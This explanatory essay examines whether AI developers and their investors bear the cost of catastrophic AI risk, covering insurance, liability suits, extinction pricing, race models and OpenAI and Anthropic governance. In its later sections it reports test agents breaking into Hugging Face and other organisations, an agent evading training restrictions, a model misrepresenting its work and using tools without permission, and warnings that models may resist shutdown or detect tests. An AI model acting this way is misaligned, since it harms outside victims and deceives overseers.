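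Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies listing on an exchange have legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But Trout's figures suggest that the warning is correct.

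The insurance cover that AI companies actually hold seems to be much smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15 percent of the damage from a hurricane like Katrina. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Setting that money aside can speed up payment, but it doesn't increase the total the company can pay.

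Ordinary business policies cover many small AI accidents, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information. They generally don't mention AI, and American courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is unclear. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI, and Berkley, AIG and Great American asked state regulators for permission to sell policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

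These changes mainly affect ordinary accidents, because insurers had already excluded much of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any one mistake, even if thousands of people sue over it.

Insurers also find AI catastrophes hard to price. A fair premium is the chance of an accident multiplied by the average loss. For a $1 trillion loss, that would be $100 million a year if the annual chance were 1 in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 100. Insurers can't use past claims to work out which chance is closer to the truth. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that insurers may not have imagined some of the possible accidents.

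They propose that one group of people should invent detailed disaster scenarios and another should estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks for part of this in its terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it told insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. With more scenarios like this, insurers would leave fewer dangers out of their prices, but they would still be guessing at the probabilities and would have no more money to pay claims.

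### Would a court make the developer pay?

So far we have assumed that the victims win in court. If they might lose, the owners' expected bill after an accident is

q × min(A, L)

where q is the probability that the victims win, A is what the company can pay and L is the harm. A company with $250 billion that does $200 billion of harm can expect to pay $20 billion if q is 10 percent. A company with only $20 billion that is certain to lose can expect to pay the same amount. Legal uncertainty can therefore give a rich company as little reason to be careful as a poor one.

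Victims would first have to prove which model caused the harm. If criminals used several companies' models to plan an attack, each developer could say that another company's model, or a textbook, had provided the crucial help. Developers may hold records of what their models did, which would make the cause easier to prove than it was for DuPont's neighbours. But they would have no such records if the criminals had downloaded a model and run it themselves.

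Much of the cost of a blackout or cyberattack might also be unrecoverable in court. American negligence law generally doesn't let people recover purely financial losses from someone they have no contract with. A shop that loses a week's sales in a blackout usually has no claim unless the accident also damaged its property. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, fishermen and hotels could claim lost income because the Oil Pollution Act specifically allowed it, but no similar federal law covers AI.

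When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible. Victims have to show that the misuse was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Several families have sued OpenAI over a mass shooting by one of its users. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Michigan Public (2026) that such cases threaten free speech and that courts shouldn't treat chatbots as defective products. He also said that such claims are growing.

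Developers' own warnings may help victims show that a disaster was foreseeable. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). This legal risk gives developers a reason to say less about the dangers. But silence is legally risky too, because it could look like concealment, which was part of the case against the tobacco companies.

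On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic listed, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in a San Francisco court. The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property.

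The groups can sue without showing that a catastrophe has already harmed them. They say they have had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the danger, and California's highest court has accepted that kind of diversion as grounds to sue under this law. To win, they must persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful. Their complaint argues that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Most judges would be reluctant to halt a whole industry on that basis, particularly when Congress has chosen not to regulate it.

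If the groups won, it would not matter whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe. A company ordered to stop would lose its business whether it was rich or poor, and the order would take effect before anyone was hurt. States are asking for similar orders. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, later asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states sued the company in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for reckless conduct. Limited liability would not protect him from that claim, because it concerns his own conduct.

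Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a federal bill that would protect developers from certain lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes while using the developers' models. Developers would have to publish details of how their models work, and would lose the protection if they were reckless.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further by exempting AI developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be exempt if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026, saying that this approach would reduce serious risks without keeping the technology from people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it,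 arguing that companies should remain accountable for the harm they cause.

For developers that met these conditions, the Illinois bill would reduce q to zero for the largest accidents, however much they could afford to pay. The Price-Anderson Act also limited liability, but it required nuclear companies to provide money for victims, while the Illinois bill would require only documents from developers.

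### Does ordinary liability already work?

Trout had argued in an earlier paper that AI companies take too little care mainly because they are judgment-proof, and he was surprised to conclude otherwise. He now blames the race between companies, founders' overconfidence, and the cost of safety research that competitors can copy. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. The company could benefit from his proposal for compulsory insurance, but the claim that most large developers could pay $20 billion is unlikely to help it sell policies.

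Others expect ordinary lawsuits to restrain the industry. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* compares the cases against OpenAI with those against cigarette makers. The tobacco cases became much stronger once internal documents showed what the companies had known. If OpenAI's documents show that its leaders understood the dangers before releasing a product, victims will find it easier to win.

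In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. That was about $3,000 per book, 2 percent of the legal maximum, according to a later lawsuit described in Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*. The settlement covered roughly half a million books, so the maximum penalty would have been more than $70 billion, which could have bankrupted the company. Simkovic argues that claimants accept less when a full award would ruin the defendant. This may partly explain the gap, although courts seldom award the maximum anyway.

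Developers can learn from a series of claims like these and become more careful, but the first claim from a catastrophe could exceed everything they own.

### The agent attacks of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites. Several of these attacks resembled Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing.

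Hugging Face and the other organisations had to deal with the intrusions, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic covered their costs, which either company could easily have afforded. Reports of the November lawsuit describe the attacks but mention no payments to the victims.

Investors kept investing in both companies. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November. It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) links the company's smaller fundraising target to doubts about spending on data centres, not to the attacks. OpenAI's revenue rose about 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, when the Hugging Face attack happened. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at its listing price.

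The valuations might have risen even more without the attacks. The harm was also small compared with either company's resources, so investors could reasonably expect the direct cost to be small. The attacks are more relevant to catastrophic risk as evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. If investors lowered their valuations because of that evidence, other news raised them by more.

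The attacks did cost OpenAI something. In September, after another agent had got around its restrictions during training, the company paused the training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. A pause can be expensive for a company racing its competitors, even without a lawsuit or proof of who caused the harm. But OpenAI set the terms of this pause itself, and the cost to shareholders depended on how long the pause lasted, not on how much the victims had lost.

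## Do investors price the possibility that AI ends civilisation?

Most investors survived the accidents in the earlier examples and could still spend the money they had left, but some AI researchers fear an accident that would kill everyone. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. About ten weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest stock market listing on record.

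Extinction would kill an AI company's shareholders along with everyone else, so the harm isn't wholly external. That ought to make them more careful than they would be about an accident that hurts only strangers. But the risk of extinction may have very little effect on the company's share price.

### What is a share worth if everyone dies?

In standard theory, the price of a share is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

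probability × value of money × payoff

where the payoff is what the share will be worth in that outcome, and the value of money is how useful an extra dollar would be to investors then, compared with a dollar today. A dollar is more useful in a depression, when people are short of money. It is useless if nobody is alive to spend it.

Suppose AI is equally likely to succeed or disappoint. A share in an AI company will be worth $200 if AI succeeds and $40 if it disappoints, while a share in a railway will be worth $100 either way. If a dollar is equally useful in both outcomes, the AI share costs $120 today and the railway share $100. The table shows how three dangers would change these prices.

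| What investors expect | AI share | Railway share |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | $120 | $100 |
| 10% chance of extinction, equally likely whether AI succeeds or disappoints | $108 | $90 |
| 10% chance of extinction, but only where AI would have succeeded | $100 | $90 |
| 10% chance of a disaster that people survive | $108 | $100 |

In the second row, both shares lose 10 percent of their value. An AI share still costs 1.2 times as much as a railway share, so investors could not tell by comparing the two prices which company might end civilisation.

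The discounts are equal only if extinction is just as likely when AI disappoints as when it succeeds. That is doubtful, because a system able to kill everyone could probably also make its owners rich. In the third row, where extinction replaces only the profitable outcomes, the AI share falls by 17 percent. AI shares may therefore carry some extra discount, but it would reflect shareholders' lost profits rather than the deaths.

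The disaster in the last row bankrupts the AI company, halves the value of the railway, and leaves people so poor that a dollar is twice as useful. The AI share costs $108, as in the second row. Its price is the same whether the accident ruins only the company or kills everyone.

Limited liability makes no difference if AI causes human extinction, because even if shareholders had to pay for all the harm they caused, nobody would be left to collect the money. The cap on losses therefore can't explain why owners would ignore extinction, though it can explain why they ignore part of a catastrophe that people survive.

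An AI share can rise in price even as the risk of extinction grows. If a breakthrough raised the chance of success from 45 to 60 percent and the chance of extinction from 10 to 20 percent, the AI share would rise from $108 to $128, while the railway share would fall from $90 to $80.

### Interest rates and insurance

Extinction would make future loan repayments worthless, so lenders who expect it should demand more interest. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would rise if people expected either extinction or very rapid growth from AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be much richer.

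A common approximation is

r = ρ + θg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, θ is how quickly extra money becomes less useful as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread over ten years would add about 1 percentage point to the rate. With θ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would add 8 points.

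High interest rates therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected riches or extinction, and heavy borrowing by governments or data centre builders could also raise them. Low long-term rates would be more informative because they would suggest that investors expected neither. But a 1 percent chance of extinction over a decade would add only 0.1 percentage points to rates, too little to detect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, which supports their claim about growth better than their claim about extinction.

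Fear of AI could make people pay more for AI shares. In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), the economist Andrew Chen suggests that investors may buy them as insurance against a future in which AI advances explosively and leaves most investors much worse off. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI takes most people's jobs, an AI share rises to $300, and a dollar becomes three times as useful to investors. That outcome adds $90 to the share's price today. It would add $30 if a dollar were only as useful as it is now.

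This insurance works only if investors survive and can still enforce their ownership. As a side effect, the higher share price makes it cheaper for AI companies to raise money for the technology their investors fear.

### What should people pay to stay alive?

Share prices don't include the value people place on staying alive. Economists estimate that value from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American government agencies put it at about $10 million or more.

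*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

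How much society should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, spending x reduces the chance of extinction to

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

where δ₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the danger that money could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In his main case, the danger is 1 percent, it arrives after ten years, and money could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

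With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, about $13,400 a year for each American. That would cut the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If people also cared about one future generation as large as today's population, the best choice would be to spend 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third, it was almost always zero. Spending nothing is best if the danger is only 0.1 percent, for example, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the main case.

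Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several objections in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Covid deaths were easy to count and it was fairly clear what people gave up by staying at home, but the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody knows exactly what spending on safety would achieve. Surveys of AI researchers may overstate the danger because of how the questions are worded. Many safety proposals would also slow AI down, so society would lose some of AI's benefits as well as the money spent.

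The most damaging objection concerns how much spending would reduce the danger. In a rough calculation, Jones assumes that spending 1 percent more would reduce the danger by 0.01 percent of its level, and finds that 1.8 percent of output should be spent on reducing it. In his main case, the same increase reduces the danger by 0.275 percent, and the recommended spending is almost nine times as large. No evidence shows which assumption is closer to the truth. But even 1 percent of American output would be roughly $290 billion a year.

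Anthropic doesn't say in its prospectus how much it spends on safety. It has said that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### One investor's refusal

Jones calculates what people should spend if they decide together, but each investor decides alone. Suppose the roughly $118 billion Anthropic raised in November will increase the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and each dollar adds equally to the danger. Someone who invested $10,000 would then have increased their own chance of death by less than 1 in a billion. If they value their life at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth about one cent to them. A fund manager who invested $1 billion would have added about 1 in 12,000 to their own risk, which is worth about $850 to avoid.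 Almost any expected profit would outweigh these sums.

But across 8 billion people, the same $10,000 causes about seven deaths on average. Almost all the harm from extinction therefore falls on people other than the investor, even though the investor would die too. Refusing to buy shares would change the danger even less, because somebody else would probably buy them.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

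A developer has far more influence over the danger than any single investor. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two rivals may race to deploy a dangerous system even if each fully takes its own destruction into account. He is mainly concerned with the United States and China, though the argument could also apply to companies.

Let V be the value of the system if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and I the cost of deploying it. The loser of the race gets a share S of the value. The rival that deploys first can expect

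(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both formulas, so it cancels out when a developer compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

For example, suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and, if safe, is worth $5 trillion to whichever of two rivals deploys it first. Deploying it costs $0.9 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 trillion. The first to deploy can expect to lose $6.4 trillion and the other $10 trillion. If a catastrophe would cost each rival $200 trillion, the expected losses are $16.4 trillion and $20 trillion. Deploying first is $3.6 trillion better in both cases. Tan calls this a "suicide region", where a developer deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe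 would cost each rival $100 trillion, that happens when the system is worth between $1 trillion and about $12 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer doesn't. If neither deploys, neither loses anything, so a larger catastrophe does deter a developer that thinks its rival might hold back. It should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 64 percent for the $100 trillion catastrophe, or below 82 percent for the $200 trillion one.

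A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, similarly finds that both sides can agree to be careful, and keep to it, if they fear the catastrophe more than they value going first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before the race begins, while in the real race each side already expects the other to speed up. Developers do sometimes wait, though delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reported.

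Tan's main result also assumes that the system is equally safe whoever deploys it. If the rival would take longer and produce a system with a 94 percent chance of being safe, coming second would cost $6 trillion on average, and waiting would be slightly better than going first. If the rival's system had only an 85 percent chance of being safe, coming second would cost $15 trillion, making the case for going first much stronger. So if a developer trusts itself more than its rivals, as every developer could at once, it has more reason to race the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

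Investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion in November 2026, so the assumption that the winner takes everything doesn't fit the AI companies' experience so far. But Tan is describing a future system that would give its owner overwhelming power, and nobody knows whether one company could keep that advantage.

### What investors said, and what they bought

After the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September, a reporter asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he said "No", according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on how much revenue AI companies could earn. Axios added that the danger might help these companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

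Others did worry, but about less extreme losses. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he was far less concerned about the end of humanity than about security and operational failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update wiped out a good part of its market value. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied widely, and that some investors feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. A reporter chose these four people, so their answers can't show how common each view was.

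Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, after a draft leaked in September. In it, the company warned that without enough safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that models might resist being shut down, and might detect when they were being tested, which would limit what the company could learn about their safety. Reuters found few, if any, earlier companies that had suggested their product could lead to human extinction.

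David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and making the company sound as normal as possible. Most of the prospectus described AI's dangers as causes of lawsuits, regulation and lost business.

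Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning. The company sold them for more than the $70 to $78 it had expected, and they rose on their first day while the Nasdaq Composite fell by about 2 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. The warning may still have affected the price, since investors had known about it for weeks and nobody can observe what they would have paid without it.

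Prediction markets did react to ordinary financial news. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters, a slower rate of growth than before, and Mowshowitz reported that the markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4 percent.

### Indifference, disbelief or hope

Investors who believe AI could end civilisation may still ignore that risk when they choose what to buy. Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and wrote that the company might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor choosing between them therefore needs to consider only the futures in which people survive.

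Many investors may not believe the warnings. President Trump called the AI companies' fears "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. It is hard to tell from an AI company's share price whether investors disbelieve the warnings or are indifferent to the danger, because the price can be high in either case.

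Smaller disasters are a better test of whether investors price in the danger from AI. Anyone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should also expect a substantial chance of serious accidents that people survive, followed by bans or government takeovers. These would hurt AI companies more than railway companies, so the risk of them should lower AI share prices in particular. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation therefore suggests that investors either think such events are unlikely or expect enormous profits if they don't happen, but we can't tell which from the valuation alone.

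More hopefully, some investors may think that funding a careful developer makes everyone safer. Anthropic presented its listing as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. On the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to develop AI at a safe pace, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, took the prospectus to show that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into the company but would not slow down unless its rivals did too.

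Funding Anthropic could reduce the risk of extinction if it helps the company overtake a less careful rival, but it could also increase the risk if the extra competition makes every developer hurry. Suppose Anthropic wins, and its systems are 2 percentage points less likely to cause extinction than the rival's would have been. If the hurry adds 3 points, the funding has still raised the risk by 1 point overall. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has measured either effect.

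The hope of making AI safer also can't explain investment in the industry as a whole. Investors gave or promised more than $200 billion to OpenAI and SpaceX in 2026, and at most one of the three companies can be the most careful.

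## Do the AI companies' ownership rules restrain their investors?

Investors who want to fund a careful developer need some reason to think it will stay careful once a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote unusual ownership rules for this purpose, an approach that Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, calls "aligned structuring". Some of the rules limited how much investors could gain, and others gave decisions to people with little or no money in the company. None of the rules makes investors liable for harm beyond the amount they invested, so their losses are capped as at any other company.

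### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which has no shareholders. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that the non-profit controlled and investors could fund. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower limits for later investors.

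In the earlier example, investors put $10 billion into a venture with a 9 percent chance of leaving them with a $300 billion company. That is 30 times their money, so a cap of 100 times their investment would not change their expected gain of $17 billion. A cap of 20 times would limit them to $200 billion and reduce their expected gain to $8 billion. They would refuse to fund the venture only if the cap were about 11 times or lower.

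A cap can also change how much risk investors want a company to take. The venture capital fund described earlier preferred plans with a 5 percent chance of turning $10 million into $1 billion, or 100 times its money. It would still prefer them with a cap of 100 times, but with a cap below 60 times it would expect to make more from the steady plan that turned $10 million into $30 million.

But a low cap gives owners less reason to protect a company that has succeeded. With a cap of 20, the safety measure that was worth $15 billion to the owners after success would be worth only $10 billion to them. The non-profit would gain the other $5 billion, so the company would have the full $15 billion incentive to buy the measure only if the non-profit had a say in the decision.

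A cap of 100 times the money invested rarely matters, because very few investments return that much. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion in November 2023 and $1.25 trillion three years later, which is less than 16 times as much. The cap could have mattered to the first investors, who bought in when the company was worth far less. But OpenAI removed it in October 2025, when investors and employees exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares. SoftBank had made part of its planned investment conditional on a restructuring, so a company that needs money may have to give up the limits it placed on investors.

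In return, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Under the cap, it had stood to receive most of its money only if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly, which gave it a reason to favour long shots. It now gains from any rise in the share price, like other shareholders.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, and no investor had the votes to overrule them.

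Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had valuable shares, and his dismissal had put a planned sale of them at risk. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

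A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the dispute did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous project. Employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. But a board that tried to stop a profitable model could face the same pressure. An AI company can't do much without its staff, and if they can take their knowledge to a richer company within days, the directors' legal power gives them little control.

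The Foundation still controls OpenAI. It owns only a minority of the shares, but it appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. When OpenAI restructured, almost the same people sat on both boards. The company also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

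These promises could change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they designed a different structure. Its prospectus divides the votes and the profits among five classes of share:

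| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | 49.9 percent of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
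| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake in the company at only about 2 percent, and the other founders' stakes are about the same size. Any four founders, who together own roughly 7 percent, can therefore decide a general shareholder vote.

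The founders' votes don't shrink if they sell their ordinary shares or if Anthropic issues new ones. If they are free to sell after the lock-up, they could sell most of their financial stake and keep control. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

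Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But a board normally can, so the trust could try to elect directors who would do so. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

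### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's powers, according to a Harvard paper described by Fortune. Under the terms in the prospectus, this power seems to have shifted towards insiders. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

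Employees could therefore settle a dispute at Anthropic, as they did at OpenAI. They have a lot to lose if the trust stops a profitable model. But each employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who plan to keep the most money for themselves have the fewest of these votes.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This weakens their personal reason to take risks for money, but it could also make them less cautious. A second billion dollars would add very little to a founder's own comfort, but a charity could use it almost as well as the first. A founder who wants to maximise what they give away may therefore accept a gamble that a founder protecting a family fortune would refuse.

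The trust's choice of directors matters more than its formal powers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Narasimhan has experience in an industry that must test its products before selling them, but neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI research.

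Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then find it harder to replace the directors quickly, even with a majority of the votes.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form.

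Delaware law, which governs both companies, gives directors a lot of freedom to strike this balance. Courts accept an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could approve. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over the balance only if they own at least $2 million of shares, or 2 percent of the company if that is less. People harmed by the company can't sue over the balance, because the balancing rule gives directors no duty to them.

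The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but seldom requires it. Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom under the business judgment rule. Being a public benefit corporation makes a larger difference when the company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary company who have decided to sell control must generally seek the best price, while directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse a high bid from a buyer they think is reckless.

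A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada but had given up the status by 2024.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose. They had reason to, because Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities and make decisions that conflicted with shareholders' financial interests. Investors still paid more than the price range Anthropic had proposed. They might have paid even more for the same company without a public purpose, but no such company exists for comparison.

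### What public shareholders can do

The Los Angeles Times asked what shareholders could do if Anthropic's management proved unequal to the challenge, and answered "Nothing." As far as voting goes, that is nearly true. Public shareholders can vote on general matters and on the directors the trust doesn't choose, but the founders can outvote them. Public shareholders also can't remove the directors the trust has chosen. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that, according to the prospectus, the structure could also block an unwanted merger or takeover.

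The founders can ignore shareholders' votes, but shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to meet its $900 billion of spending commitments, so a low share price would make it more expensive to hire staff and raise money for computing.

Founders also control the other large developers, which have no trust like Anthropic's. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Musk controls xAI's owner, SpaceX, whose listing in June concentrated power in his hands.

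### How investors responded to the pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused the training of new models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but had resumed by mid-September. It paused again later that month, and then cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed safety tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was more likely than earlier versions to misrepresent what it had done, and it used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it lost time and sales but not its whole investment.

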